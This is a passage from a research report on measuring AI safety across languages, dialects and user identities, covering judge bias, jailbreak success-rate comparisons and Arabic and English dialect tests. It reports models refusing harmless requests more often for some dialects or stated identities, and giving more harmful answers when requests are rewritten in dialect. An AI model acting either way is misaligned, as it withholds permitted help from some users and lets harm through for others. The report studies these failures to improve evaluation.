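These models are all fairly small, and the test did not compare languages. Zhang and colleagues did, and found that prompts with mixed outcomes were more common in Javanese, Bengali and Swahili than in English. English had the highest unsafe rate overall, so more frequent failures in the other languages don't fully explain this difference. A single run is therefore least informative in the languages that matter most when testing for uneven safety.

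The study used ten runs per prompt, a number chosen after a simulation in which one underlying factor, a model's general safety, drove the results. The main factor recovered only 24% of the variance with one run per prompt, 73% with ten runs, and more than 85% with thirty. A simple calculation gives a similar figure for ten runs. If 24% of the variance in a single run is signal and 76% is noise, averaging ten runs divides the noise by ten, so signal makes up 76% of the remaining variance.

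These percentages describe how clear the pattern across models and prompts is. They don't mean that a language's average rate from one run is mostly noise, because averaging over hundreds of prompts also reduces the effect of chance.

### Planning a study with generalizability theory

Adding prompts, runs or judges reduces a different kind of error in each case. Researchers can work out which of these a study needs by using generalizability theory, which comes from educational testing. They first run a small crossed study to estimate how much variance comes from each source, then calculate how precise various larger designs would be.

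Anand uses the theory to plan tests in which AI judges score the quality of AI systems' answers. The same reasoning works with languages in place of systems. If every language gets the same requests and the same judges, the error variance of one language's average, relative to the others, is roughly

error variance = A / requests + B / judges + C / (requests × runs) + D / (requests × runs × judges)

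A is the interaction between language and request, B is the variance of judges' biases towards particular languages, C is run-to-run variation, and D is judges' errors on individual answers. The requests' overall difficulty and the judges' overall strictness cancel out because they affect every language equally.

Adding requests reduces every part except B. The table shows this with A = 0.015 and C = 0.125 (from the invented example earlier in the report), B = 0.0009 (a typical bias of 3 percentage points) and D = 0.05.

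| Requests | Runs per request | Judges | Typical error in a language's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 | 1 | 3.9 points |
| 300 | 10 | 1 | 3.2 points |
| 3,000 | 1 | 1 | 3.1 points |
| 30,000 | 1 | 1 | 3.0 points |
| 300 | 1 | 3 | 2.9 points |
| 300 | 10 | 3 | 2.0 points |

Three judges scoring 300 requests give a slightly smaller error than one judge scoring 30,000. With one judge, the error can't fall below 3 points no matter how many requests that judge scores, so two languages would have to differ by about 8 points (1.96 × √2 × 3) before judge bias became an unlikely explanation.

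This matters more when the real differences between languages are small. Anand expresses the limit as a ceiling on reliability. For languages, the ceiling would be the variance of their true rates divided by the sum of that variance and B. If the true rates typically lie 5 points from their average, the ceiling with one judge is 25 / (25 + 9), or 74%. If they lie 15 points away, it is 96%. Judge bias of this size could easily account for a gap like the one between English and Spanish, but not for the one between English and Zulu in 2023.

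The 3-point bias is an assumption, and the agreement figures from Zhang and colleagues don't show whether a judge is stricter in one language than in another. The evidence that the choice of judge matters comes from related problems. In Messing's safety test, that choice accounted for 44% of the variance of the average score. The usual standard errors, which ignore such choices, were less than half the correct size. Using three judges and three wordings of their instructions would roughly halve the error, at nine times the cost. A design costing 120 times as much would reduce it by only another 5%. *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (2026), a multilingual study of quality ratings, attributed 8.7% of the variance to the judge and 4.3% to language.

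Better scoring instructions can reduce the number of judges needed for reliable scores. On MT-Bench, a test of chat quality, Anand found that reaching a reliability of 0.8 with 30 questions took 18 judges using a generic rubric, but only three using the test's own instructions, which include a wider scale and some reference answers.

Extra judges help only if their biases differ. Anand found that judges from different model families disagreed about twice as much as judges from the same family, so three versions of one model are less useful than three models from different families. If every AI judge overlooks the same kind of harm in Somali, averaging their scores won't remove the error, and only labels from people who know the language can reveal it.

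### When two success rates are comparable

Even precise rates may not be comparable. Chouldechova and colleagues set two conditions for a meaningful comparison. The rates must represent comparable quantities (*conceptual coherence*), which may not hold if the number of attempts differs. The test must also measure those quantities accurately (*measurement validity*), which judge error can prevent.

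One paper reported 89% success for a new jailbreak and 31% for an older one. The new method chose the best of 392 answers to each request, while the older one had a single answer. A request with a 1% chance of success per attempt has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 attempts. Nguyen and colleagues found a similar effect without any jailbreak. When Llama 2 answered each of their 50 English requests once, the AI judge counted no successes. When it answered each one 100 times, half of the requests succeeded at least once.

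The 2023 GPT-4 study's headline figure of 79% can be misread in the same way, because it allows four attempts, one per language, while the English figure allows only one. Four independent attempts in English would still succeed only about 4% of the time, so the extra attempts explain little of that gap, though they could explain most of a smaller one.

Reporting only the most striking result has a similar effect. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, tested nine settings of one jailbreak on a small model. The most effective setting succeeded 69% of the time, but the average across all nine was 40%. Highlighting the worst of ten languages is the same kind of selection. If a model's true failure rate were 10% in all ten, and a study scored 300 independent answers in each, the highest measured rate would typically be nearly 13% by chance.

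The test requests must also be harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues checked ten supposedly forbidden political prompts from one test set and found that answering only one would clearly break the developer's policy. GPT-5.2 rated 45 of MultiJail's 315 requests as harmless or mostly harmless. If a judge marks helpful answers to such requests as unsafe, the model will look more dangerous in languages where it is merely more helpful.

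Machado, Macedo and colleagues (2025), in *A methodological analysis of prompt perturbations*, reviewed 40 papers on safety evaluation and found that only 10% used statistical methods to examine their success rates more closely.

### A design for comparing languages

A sound comparison uses the same requests in every language, in translations that native speakers have checked, and includes harmless versions to measure false refusals. It makes the same number of attempts in each language, at a temperature that people use in practice. When comparing averages, adding new requests helps more than repeating runs, because it reduces the error from interaction between request and language as well as the run-to-run error. Repeated runs are essential for finding requests that fail only in some languages, and ten per request is reasonable.

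The labels should distinguish harmful help, refusal and failure to understand, and the study should report missing scores for each language. *AfriGuard* does part of this by rating safety and language quality separately. Three judges from different developers should score the answers, using instructions tested in a pilot study.

People who know each language should then label a few hundred answers in it, including some that the judges flagged and some that they passed. With 300 safe answers, a false-alarm rate of 5% has a margin of error of about 2.5 percentage points. Where possible, the same bilingual raters should label answers in both languages, since separate panels would repeat the problem Ford and colleagues had with English and Spanish.

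With 300 requests, ten languages, ten runs and three AI judges, each model would produce 30,000 answers and require 90,000 judgements. Collecting that many answers is feasible, since Zhang and colleagues collected about 31,000 from each of their 61 configurations. The few thousand human labels would be harder to get, especially in languages with few trained annotators.

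## Do dialects of one language differ in safety as languages do?

The rate at which models give harmful answers seems to vary less between dialects than between languages. When researchers put harmful requests into regional Arabic instead of Standard Arabic, unsafe answers rose by at most about 5 percentage points on average, and for one model they hardly changed. The effect can be larger on harmless speech, which some models and filters block two or three times as often when it is in dialect.

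### What a dialect test holds constant

Switching dialects changes a request less than translating it from English into Zulu, which changes the words, the grammar and how well the model understands the request. Arabic speakers use Modern Standard Arabic for formal writing but converse in regional varieties with their own grammar, vocabulary and spelling. Researchers can write the same request in both with almost no change in meaning, and a capable model usually understands both. In *Mizan*, a test of Iraqi Arabic (Alseelawi and Aljumaily, 2026), leading models made only isolated mistakes on multiple-choice questions about Iraqi words and facts. So if a model is less safe in a dialect, poor understanding is a less likely explanation than it was in the Somali test.

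The meaning is only nearly constant because most studies use machine-written dialect, and translation can change a request's tone as well as its grammar. Machine-written dialect may also be too mild. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) warns that synthetic versions of the dialect understate the effects of real speech.

A model may protect dialect speakers less by helping with harmful requests that it would refuse in the standard variety. It may also harm them by treating their harmless speech as dangerous.

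### Harmful requests in six varieties of Arabic

In *SalamahBench*, Abdelnasser, Alharbi and colleagues (2026) collected 8,270 harmful requests in Standard Arabic and used Gemini 3.5 Flash to rewrite each one in five regional varieties. They gave every version once, at temperature zero, to three models built for Arabic. They counted an attack as successful if a judge model, Qwen3Guard, classified the answer as unsafe or controversial.

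The table gives attack success rates, with eleven categories of harm weighted equally. The last column is the *dialect shift*, the average change from Standard Arabic in percentage points, with its 95% margin of error.

| Model | Standard | Saudi | Egyptian | Syrian | Lebanese | Moroccan | Dialect shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALLaM 2 | 7.4% | 6.2% | 5.8% | 6.6% | 6.4% | 8.3% | −0.8 ± 0.9 |
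| Fanar 2 | 11.4% | 12.9% | 12.9% | 12.7% | 13.6% | 12.5% | +1.5 ± 1.1 |
| Karnak 1 | 21.5% | 24.1% | 24.8% | 25.7% | 26.6% | 25.9% | +3.9 ± 1.2 |

Karnak was less safe in every dialect, by between 2.6 points (± 1.5) in Saudi Arabic and 5.1 points (± 1.6) in Lebanese. Fanar was also less safe in every dialect, but by smaller amounts, from 1.1 points (± 1.5) in Moroccan to 2.2 (± 1.4) in Lebanese. Only its Saudi and Lebanese differences remain statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons. ALLaM's average change is not distinguishable from zero, although the model was significantly safer in Saudi and Egyptian Arabic.

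The choice of model matters far more than the dialect. Someone writing to ALLaM in Egyptian Arabic is much less likely to get a harmful answer than someone writing to Karnak in Standard Arabic. Differences between models account for about 98% of the variance among the 18 rates in the table, differences between varieties for 1%, and the interaction between the two for 1%. These shares, calculated from the published rates, apply to averages. Among single answers, the variety accounts for about 0.04% of the variance, compared with 0.4% for language in Ford and colleagues' English–Spanish test. Even for Karnak's largest gap, between Standard and Lebanese Arabic, the variety accounts for only about 0.4%.

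Qwen3Guard agreed with human labels on 85% of a sample of 1,440 answers. Dialect probably didn't bias its ratings much, because 98.5% of those answers were in Standard Arabic, whichever variety the prompt used. The absolute rates of unsafe answers are less certain, because two other judge models flagged only 23% and 7% of the answers that people had marked as unsafe. The weaker of the two ranked Karnak as the safest model.

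### One category behind the Moroccan result

ALLaM's rate rose only in the Moroccan dialect, and most of that increase came from requests about intellectual property, such as copyright violations. The table below shows the change by category, with the nine smaller categories averaged together.

| Category | Standard Arabic | Moroccan | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intellectual property | 22.9% | 40.4% | +17.5 |
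| Weapons of mass destruction | 19.5% | 14.3% | −5.2 |
| Average of the other nine | 4.3% | 4.1% | −0.3 |
| Average of all eleven | 7.4% | 8.3% | +0.9 |

If Moroccan Arabic weakened ALLaM's safety evenly, the model would be about 0.9 points less safe in every category than in Standard Arabic. For intellectual property, the drop in safety was 16.6 points larger than that, so the effect of dialect depended on the topic of the request (a group-by-request interaction). Without this category, ALLaM would have been about 0.8 points safer in Moroccan than in Standard Arabic, much as it was in the other dialects.

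The published percentages imply that the category has 166 requests, of which 38 succeeded in Standard Arabic and 67 in Moroccan Arabic. The test has 8,270 requests per variety, but these 29 extra successes were enough to turn a decrease into an increase because each category has equal weight, however few requests it contains.

When the same calculation covers all of ALLaM's rates, for eleven categories in six varieties, category accounts for about 93% of the variance, variety for 1% and their interaction for 6%. Some of the interaction is chance, since several categories had only a few failures, but about four-fifths of the interaction comes from intellectual property and weapons, where the changes were largest.

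Abdelnasser and colleagues separately tested Qwen 3.8, a general multilingual model, and intellectual property also stood out there. Qwen's success rate in that category rose from 3.0% in Standard Arabic to between 17.5% and 33.1% in the dialects, which accounts for more than half of its average dialect shift. Karnak's rate for intellectual property was about 60% in every variety.

Translation could explain part of this pattern. Every model received the same rewritten requests, so a change of meaning could have affected several models at once. Native speakers have so far checked only a sample of 120 translations into Egyptian, a dialect in which ALLaM and Fanar showed some of their smallest increases for intellectual property. The weapons results are harder to explain this way, because the same rewritten requests succeeded less often in the dialects with ALLaM but more often with Karnak,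 whose rate rose from 42.9% to between 50% and 59%. At least some of the interaction therefore depends on the model.

### Prompts written by native speakers

Zaghouani, Biswas and colleagues avoided the translation problem in *ArabicDialectSafety* (August 2026) by having native speakers write prompts in Standard Arabic and five dialects. They gave 500 harmful prompts to seven models. The share of unsafe answers ranged from 0.2% for Qwen3.6-plus to 4.6% for GPT-4o mini, with Fanar 2 at 1.0%.

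These low rates are weak evidence about gaps between dialects because they combine all six varieties. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave only three unsafe answers, which leaves little room for a large gap, but GPT-4o mini's 23 could be concentrated in one dialect. The prompts also differ from one variety to another, so even separate rates wouldn't isolate the effect of dialect.

The true rates of unsafe answers are probably also higher than the measured ones, because the judge, GPT-5.2, tended to miss harm. It agreed with a human annotator on 77.7% of 242 answers, with a moderate kappa of 0.44. If those answers came from this test, the agreement rate and kappa imply that the annotator marked at least 70 of them as unsafe, while the judge flagged only 60 of all 3,500.

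Dialect wording alone also seems to be a weak way to get past a model's safeguards. In an ablation, Xu (2026, *What Drives Dialectal Jailbreaks?*) found that the dialect wording was not the main reason one class of attacks succeeded.

### Refusing more of everything, or less

Zbib, Bazzi and Mohanna (2026), in *Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal*, measured both kinds of harm on the same prompts. They put 210 harmful and 520 harmless prompts into several forms of Arabic, including Egyptian and Arabizi, which is Arabic typed in Latin letters. About half of the harmless prompts were about sensitive subjects. The table gives refusal rates for three of the five models.

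| Model | Form of Arabic | Harmless prompts refused | Harmful prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALLaM | Standard | 10.8% | 94.8% |
| ALLaM | Egyptian | 31.3% | 95.2% |
| ALLaM | Arabizi | 45.0% | 70.0% |
| Llama-3-8B | Standard | 16.0% | 94.3% |
| Llama-3-8B | Egyptian | 24.8% | 86.7% |
| Llama-3-8B | Arabizi | 49.6% | 83.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Standard | 4.0% | 88.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Egyptian | 7.5% | 73.8% |
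| Qwen2.5-7B | Arabizi | 8.3% | 30.0% |

ALLaM appears to treat Egyptian and Standard Arabic alike when tested only on harmful prompts, but it refused harmless prompts almost three times as often in Egyptian. Dialect accounts for about 6% of the variance in its refusals of harmless prompts and almost none for harmful ones. The newer ALLaM 2's slightly better Egyptian result in *SalamahBench* could reflect the same tendency to refuse, but that test had no harmless prompts to check this.

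Qwen mostly had the opposite problem, refusing fewer harmful prompts in Egyptian. Llama had both problems, refusing more harmless prompts and fewer harmful ones. A single refusal rate over all the prompts would partly hide Llama's two changes because they move the rate in opposite directions.

Changing the script had a much larger effect than changing the dialect. The difference between Standard Arabic and Arabizi, which is Arabic written in Latin letters, accounts for about 36% of the variance in Qwen's refusals of harmful prompts. This is similar to the 34% for English and Zulu in the 2023 test of GPT-4. Changing the script can therefore affect refusals as much as changing the language, at least in a small model that may have been trained on little Arabizi.

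The Arabizi figures are less reliable than the others. Annotators found 22 of 30 sampled Arabizi prompts natural or mostly natural, compared with 27 of 30 Egyptian ones, and the judge's accuracy was 77.5% on Arabizi and 90% on Egyptian. Zbib and colleagues also examined answers to 44 harmful prompts, in all forms of Arabic, that models had not effectively refused. Only 25 of the answers were harmful. The rest were mixed or confused, or safely redirected the user.

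Over-policing also occurs in a leading model. Alseelawi and Aljumaily gave 27 systems questions in Standard and Iraqi Arabic, and Claude Fable 5 refused seven that asked what everyday Iraqi words meant, including the words for "now", "good" and "tea house". Six of the seven refusals made up 12% of the Iraqi comprehension questions, and the refusals recurred in three separate runs. Claude Fable 5 refused no questions in Standard Arabic, and the other 26 systems, including other Claude models, refused none in either variety.

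Anthropic's service returned no text for these questions and classed each as a cybersecurity risk. This suggests a safety filter reacted to unfamiliar words, though outsiders can't see whether the filter was part of the model. Few questions were affected, but anyone testing only in Standard Arabic would have found no false refusals.

The evidence for English dialects is more limited. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) reports that Llama 3.1-8B refused 42% of prompts in African American English and 39% in standard American English, while two other models refused almost no prompts in either dialect. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) found that Gemma 3 12B refused less often when users wrote in a dialect than when they stated their identity.

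### Filters that mistake dialect for harm

Over-policing of dialect predates chatbots. Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025), in *Rejected Dialects*, review 2019 research showing that hate-speech classifiers were more likely to label tweets as offensive if they were in African American Language, the term the researchers prefer for the dialect. The classifiers had learned from labels written by people who often didn't know the dialect or the social context.

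Newer filters can make similar mistakes. Kim, Choi and Kim (2026) tested filters that screen prompts for image generators in *Not Safe for All*. They took 2,216 harmful and 2,400 harmless prompts in standard American English and had GPT-5.4 rewrite them in five other varieties of English. The open-source filter NSFW-T wrongly flagged 15.6% of the harmless prompts in standard English, 32.4% in African American English and 43.8% in Chicano English. The gap between standard and Chicano English gives a dialect share of about 9.5%, far above any share for harmful requests in *SalamahBench*.

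Other dialects and filters showed different patterns. NSFW-T's false-positive rate was almost unchanged in Indian English and fell to 8.0% in Jamaican English. OpenAI's moderation service flagged almost no harmless prompts, but it caught fewer of the harmful ones in dialect (25.4% in Jamaican English, compared with 30.0% in standard English). A single correction for all dialects would therefore make some of these errors worse.

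To check whether the filters were just reacting to unusual text, Kim and colleagues added enough random typos to each standard prompt to make it as different from the original as the dialect version was, according to an automatic measure of similarity. The typos changed NSFW-T's average false-positive rate by less than half a point, so unfamiliar spelling alone can't explain the increase for Chicano or African American English.

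However, the test does not completely rule out a change in meaning. One rewritten prompt described an unmade bed as "all messed up", which a filter could rate as more negative. On the same similarity measure, harmless Chicano prompts scored 0.61 against their originals, barely above the 0.56 for two unrelated prompts of the same type. Either GPT-5.4 changed these prompts a great deal or the measure handles the dialect badly. The researchers translated the prompts back into standard English and found little change in meaning or toxicity, but no native speakers checked them.

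They also trained filters of the same design as NSFW-T on different mixtures of dialects. When filters were trained only on standard English, their false-positive rates on the dialects differed from their rate on standard English by an average of 11.5 points. The average difference fell to 5.2 points when dialect made up 0.5% of the training data, and to 0.1 points at 1%. Results varied widely between training runs at the two lowest levels of dialect data.

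This is good evidence that missing training data can cause over-policing. With 1% dialect data, the filters were right more than 99.9% of the time, but real dialect would probably be harder to learn. GPT-5.4 wrote both the training and the test prompts, so a filter could learn GPT-5.4's version of each dialect. The harmful and harmless prompts also came from different collections, which may have made them easy to tell apart.

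A safety filter can be less accurate in one dialect than in others even when it is trained on prompts by native speakers. Zaghouani and colleagues trained a classifier to separate safe Arabic prompts from unsafe ones. Its accuracy was at least 96% in Standard Arabic and four of the dialects but only 87% in Moroccan, even though the data contained more Moroccan prompts than Algerian or Palestinian ones. The researchers suspect that the underlying model was pretrained on too little North African Arabic, but the classifier's 96% accuracy in Algerian doesn't fit that explanation well.

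### Errors in the scores used for training

Dialect bias can also enter during training, through the reward model that scores a model's answers. Mire and colleagues tested 17 reward models on 1,843 prompts, each with a better and a worse answer. Software with fixed rules for grammar and spelling rewrote the prompts and both answers in African American Language. On the rewritten text, all 17 models chose the better answer less often, by about 4 percentage points on average and 7 at most. The drop was statistically significant for 12 of them.

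The errors went in both directions. When a user asked for a partner's phone PIN, one reward model preferred a refusal in standard English but preferred the answer that gave a PIN in the dialect. When a user asked where to have a sick dog put down, another preferred a supportive answer in standard English but a refusal in the dialect. Training a chatbot on such scores could teach it to answer harmful requests and refuse harmless ones, though the researchers did not train one to test this.

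The 4-point drop may not apply to ordinary conversations. The software rewrote both the prompts and the answers, so the drop combines trouble with a user's dialect and trouble with answers written in it, whereas most chatbots would reply in standard English. The rules also produce somewhat artificial text, which people familiar with the dialect rated at about 3 out of 5 for naturalness.

A second experiment suggests that this artificiality matters. On the machine-written text, all 17 models gave higher scores to standard English than to African American Language. On 2,365 pairs of texts written by people, mostly tweets, only six models significantly favoured standard English, while nine favoured African American Language. These models don't normally score text like tweets without a prompt, so this doesn't show that the bias disappears in real speech. But it is unclear how much of the bias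 on the machine-written text comes from the dialect itself and how much from the software's version of it.

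## Does it matter who the user appears to be?

A user's apparent identity seems to affect refusals much less than the choice of model or the topic of the request. Where a share can be calculated, stated race or politics usually accounts for about 1% or 2% of the variation in refusals. The group a request is about can matter more than the user's apparent identity. Most of this evidence comes from harmless prompts, so it is more informative about false refusals than about harmful answers.

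### Four kinds of "user group"

Studies of user groups change four different things, and a gap means something different in each case.

| What changes | Example | What a gap would show |
|---|---|---|
| An identity the user states | The user mentions being Black | The model reacts to what people say about themselves |
| An identity the wording implies | The user writes in African American English | The model reacts to how people write |
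| A persona the model adopts | The developer tells the model to answer as a Muslim woman | Role-play changes the model's behaviour |
| A group the request is about | The user asks for insulting jokes about Mexicans | The model protects some groups more than others |

Only the first two concern the person using the model. A high refusal rate can also be good or bad for the group. Black users get worse service if a model refuses more of their harmless requests, but Black people are better protected if it refuses more requests for insults about them.

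*Persistent Personas?* (2025) found that, early in a conversation, models playing a persona answered more harmful requests and refused more harmless ones than models without a persona. As conversations went on, the models refused more of the harmful requests, moving back towards their behaviour without a persona. Developers who test a persona only on the first message would therefore get results that don't represent longer conversations.

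### Fifteen personas and sixteen models

In *No for Some, Yes for Others*, Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues (2025) compared the effects of persona, model, task and wording on false refusals. They tested 16 small and medium-sized open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families with 15 personas defined by gender, race, religion or disability. The models had to decide whether one sentence follows from another (natural language inference), whether a text is polite, or whether it is offensive.

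Each prompt came in nine wordings, so testing every persona with every wording would have taken 135 prompts per text. The researchers instead drew ten combinations at random for each text, which gave about 127,000 prompts per model. The random draw keeps the comparison fair because no persona is likely to get a harder set of texts or wordings than the others.

The average false refusal rate was 1.37% for inference, 5.64% for politeness and 14.68% for offensiveness. These averages depend heavily on two old models, Llama 2 7B and 13B, which produced 72% of all refusals when the tasks are weighted equally. Without them, the average for offensiveness falls to about 5%.

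Newer Llama and Qwen models refused far less often. On the offensiveness task, the rate fell from 87% for Llama 2 13B to 0.1% for Llama 3.2 3B, and from 17% for Qwen 1.5 32B to zero for Qwen 2.5 32B. Gemma's rate rose, from 0.2% for the original 7B model to 13% for Gemma 2 9B. *Demographic Prompting at Scale* (2026) also found low rates in a separate test of small open models, where the highest was about 4%, for Llama 3.2 3B on a toxicity task.

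### The Wasserstein sensitivity index

To rank the four factors, Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues used an index based on the *Wasserstein distance*, which measures how much work it takes to turn one distribution into another. For a yes/no outcome, the distance is the share of answers that would have to change. If a model refuses 7% of prompts overall and 15% of those with a certain persona, the distance for that persona is 8 percentage points.

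The index averages these distances over all the values of a factor and divides by the largest average possible:

index = average |rate for each value − overall rate| / [2p(1 − p)]

Here p is the overall refusal rate. The index is 0 if the factor makes no difference and 1 if it completely determines whether the model refuses.

This index uses absolute differences, while the between-group share of variance uses squared ones, so small differences count for much more in the index. In the earlier example of a model that refuses 90% of requests in English and 60% in another language, language has a between-group share of 12% but an index of 0.40. An index of 0.40 therefore doesn't mean that the factor explains 40% of the variation.

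The researchers found that the model mattered most, followed by the task, the persona and the wording. The table gives both measures for the first three, calculated from the published refusal rates with equal weight for every model and task. The persona figures are approximate because the paper gives average rates for only 10 of the 15 personas.

| Factor | Wasserstein index | Share of variance |
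|---|---|---|
| Model | 0.68 | 27% |
| Task | 0.37 | 5% |
| Persona | 0.16 | 1% |

The order is the same on both measures, but persona looks far less important as a share of variance. The interaction between model and task accounts for another 14% of the variance, because a few models refused the offensiveness task very often while most models rarely refused anything.

The 1% is an average over many models that almost never refused. In the older Llama models that refused often, the rate was 48% for a Black persona and 41% for a White one. Across all models, the White persona had the second-highest rate, at 12.3%, compared with 14.7% for Black and 4.2% for able-bodied. So the models don't seem to react only to disadvantaged groups. Any mention of a Black or White person next to a possibly offensive text may be enough to trigger a refusal.

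Wording comes last in the ranking, but for some models nearly all refusals came from one type of wording. On the offensiveness task, Gemma 2 9B refused 40% of the prompts that let it answer freely. These made up a third of all prompts and account for nearly all of its 13% average refusal rate. Qwen 1.5 32B shows the same pattern. Telling either model to answer only with a label nearly eliminated its refusals. In Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues' logistic regression, the coefficients for wording also vary almost as much as those for persona, with standard deviations of about 0.7 and 0.8 in log-odds, respectively.

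Some of these answers may not be refusals. The researchers counted an answer as a refusal if it began with certain phrases, including "no" followed by a comma or full stop, and didn't check a sample by hand. Several prompts asked whether a person from some group would classify a text in a certain way, and a real answer to that can start with "no".

### What the persona test leaves out

The study doesn't measure how much refusals vary between texts within a task. Neither the index nor the regression accounts for the individual text, so a text that nearly every model refused to classify looks the same as one refused at random. Each text appeared in ten versions, so the researchers could estimate this variation from data they already have.

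The prompts also asked how a persona, such as a Muslim person, would classify a text, so the group was part of the question and not a description of the user. A model that declines may be avoiding a generalisation about Muslims, and avoiding one has some merit. It might still answer a Muslim user who asked whether the same text was offensive.

This also weakens the comparison with prompts that had no persona. Gemma 2 9B almost never refused those prompts on the offensiveness task, but they asked for the model's own classification, which is an easier request than asking for a prediction about a whole group.

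### A stated identity and a dialect

*Dialect vs Demographics* comes closer to a test with real users. The researchers gave two open models about 2,200 unfinished Wikipedia sentences on gender, race, religion and politics, and asked for a one-sentence response to each. In three conditions, the user claimed to be a Black, White or Singaporean man who worked as a sales executive. In the other three, the user gave no biography, and the instruction was in standard English, African American English or Singlish (Singapore English).

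Qwen-3-VL-8B never refused. For Gemma-3-12B, stating a Black identity raised the refusal rate by 7.5 percentage points compared with stating a White one, after adjustment for differences between prompts. Stating a Singaporean identity lowered it by 1.8 points.

Of the 1,743 refusals the study counted, only 38 were outright. The other 1,705 were *soft refusals*, in which Gemma asked for the full prompt or for more context instead of completing the task.

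| Condition | Soft refusals | Outright refusals | Total rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated Black identity | 630 | 7 | 28.9% |
| Stated White identity | 440 | 15 | 20.7% |
| Stated Singaporean identity | 408 | 6 | 18.8% |
| African American English, no biography | 116 | 3 | 5.4% |
| Standard English, no biography | 95 | 5 | 4.5% |
| Singlish, no biography | 16 | 2 | 0.8% |

The researchers argue that soft refusals should count because users don't get what they asked for, and that unclear prompts can't explain the gaps because every condition used the same prompts. Both points are fair. But asking for the rest of an unfinished sentence is reasonable, and it is weak evidence that a safety mechanism was involved. Outright refusals are better evidence, and they were more common with a stated White identity than a Black one (15 against 7), though that difference could easily be chance.

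### Does dialect remove refusals?

For African American English, nearly all of the drop in refusals from 28.9% to 5.4% seems to come from removing the biography. The refusal rate for standard English without a biography is slightly lower, at 4.5%, and the difference is small enough to be due to chance. The table therefore doesn't support the paper's description of a "dialect jailbreak", in which dialect brings refusals close to zero, for African American English.

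The paper's labels obscure this by presenting standard English without a biography as the "implicit" White condition. The figure for White users also falls from 20.7% to 4.5% when the biography is removed, with no change of dialect.

Singlish seems to have had its own effect, since 0.8% is well below 4.5%. However, the study used only one Singlish instruction, so its particular wording could be the cause. The sentence to complete also stayed in standard English. All the prompts were harmless, so even a real drop in refusals would not show that dialect gets harmful requests past a model's safeguards. The Arabic results in the previous section are better evidence on that question.

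Across the six conditions, whether the prompt included a biography accounts for about 8% of the variance in Gemma's refusals. Among prompts that stated a Black or White identity, whether the identity was Black or White accounts for about 0.9%. No condition had the user mention only a job, so the effect of a biography could come from stating a race or from any personal introduction.

### Why the variance between prompts is so large

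The researchers also fitted a mixed-effects model, which estimated the variance between prompts at 100.4 on the log-odds scale. Prompts account for about 97% of the random variation when the conventional 3.29 is added for chance. By comparison, the variance between requests in Ford and colleagues' English–Spanish test was 3.0, which is already large.

A variance of 100 means a standard deviation of 10, and a prompt one standard deviation above average has about 22,000 times the average prompt's odds of refusal. With a spread this wide, most prompts must have refusal probabilities close to 0% or 100%. If the log-odds follow a normal distribution, only about one prompt in six has a refusal probability between 5% and 95% when the user states a White identity.

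The published counts show that most prompts with the same outcome in all six conditions were never refused. Gemma refused 706 prompts in some conditions but not in others. It refused at most 18 in all six, because it refused only 18 in Singlish. That leaves at least 1,477 prompts, about two-thirds of the total, that it never refused.

The exact figure of 100.4 means little because it depends heavily on the assumed normal distribution. Six answers without a refusal fit a refusal probability of 1% about as well as one of 0.0001%, but these probabilities are far apart in log-odds. The 97% also leaves out the average effects of identity and topic, which the model estimates separately. The prompt clearly mattered a great deal, but these figures don't show that it explains 97% of refusals.

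In a simpler version of the statistical model, the odds that Gemma refused were about four times as high for users identified as Black as for users identified as White. This increase makes no visible difference for the many prompts that Gemma almost never refused.

The researchers treat the 706 mixed prompts as evidence that identity triggers refusals, because the text was the same each time. But each prompt ran only once in each condition, so some would be mixed by chance. Looking only at the mixed prompts also makes the gap between stated Black and White identities appear larger, at about 26 points compared with 8 points over all prompts.

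### Newer models and political questions

Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) tested more recent models in *Framing the Narrative*. They wrote 2,700 user biographies that combined political ideology, race, gender, age and education, and followed them with questions from national election surveys, which the models had to answer on a five-point scale.

Claude Haiku 5.5 declined 17.9% of the time on the first attempt. The rate was 25.5% for conservative users, 16.2% for liberal users and 11.9% for users described as neutral, so ideology accounted for about 2% of the variation in whether the model declined. Topic mattered far more. The model declined 72% of the time on abortion and 2.5% of the time on the war in Ukraine. If a tenth of the questions were about abortion, that topic alone would account for about a fifth of the variation. GPT-6 Luna declined only 2.4% of the time, and no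 user characteristic changed its rate by as much as 5 percentage points.

The developer may well have intended the model to decline to take a side on abortion, so the overall rates aren't evidence of a fault. The gap between conservative and liberal users is harder to justify, because both groups asked the same questions.

The effect of race depended on the model. Claude Haiku 5.5 and Llama 4 Scout most often refused users described as White, but Llama 3.1 8B refused only one of the other nine groups less often. Llama 3.1 8B refused Indigenous users 43% of the time and every other group between 25% and 31% of the time.

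In Llama 3.1 8B, too, the effect of the user's apparent group depends on the request. Among the five groups with published results by topic, Indigenous users had the highest refusal rate on nine of the ten topics. On gun control, for example, their rate was 32%, compared with 10% for White users. On the tenth topic, Indigenous rights, Indigenous users had the lowest rate, at 44%, compared with 57% for Hispanic users.

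Evidence about harmful requests is scarcer and mostly concerns personal details other than race or politics. *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks* (2026) tested chatbots that remember past conversations and found that adding a stored user profile increased attack success by about 7% over memory alone. The increase was greatest for self-harm and medical advice. The researchers suggest that a profile can make a harmful request look like a legitimate personal need.

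### When some groups get more toxic prompts

Tests that compare how a model handles requests about different groups have to account for *composition effects*. A group can have a high refusal rate simply because more of the prompts about it are toxic. In the invented example below, the model treats two groups identically.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of prompts that are toxic | 70% | 30% |
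| Refusal of toxic prompts | 40% | 40% |
| Refusal of harmless prompts | 5% | 5% |
| Observed refusal rate | 29.5% | 15.5% |
| Rate if half the prompts were toxic | 22.5% | 22.5% |

The observed gap of 14 points disappears when both groups have the same mix of prompts. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) made this adjustment in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, an audit of 21 open models. They calculated what each group's refusal rate would be if its mix of toxic and harmless prompts matched that of the whole test, then subtracted that from the observed rate. In the example, this gives +7 points for group A and −7 for group B.

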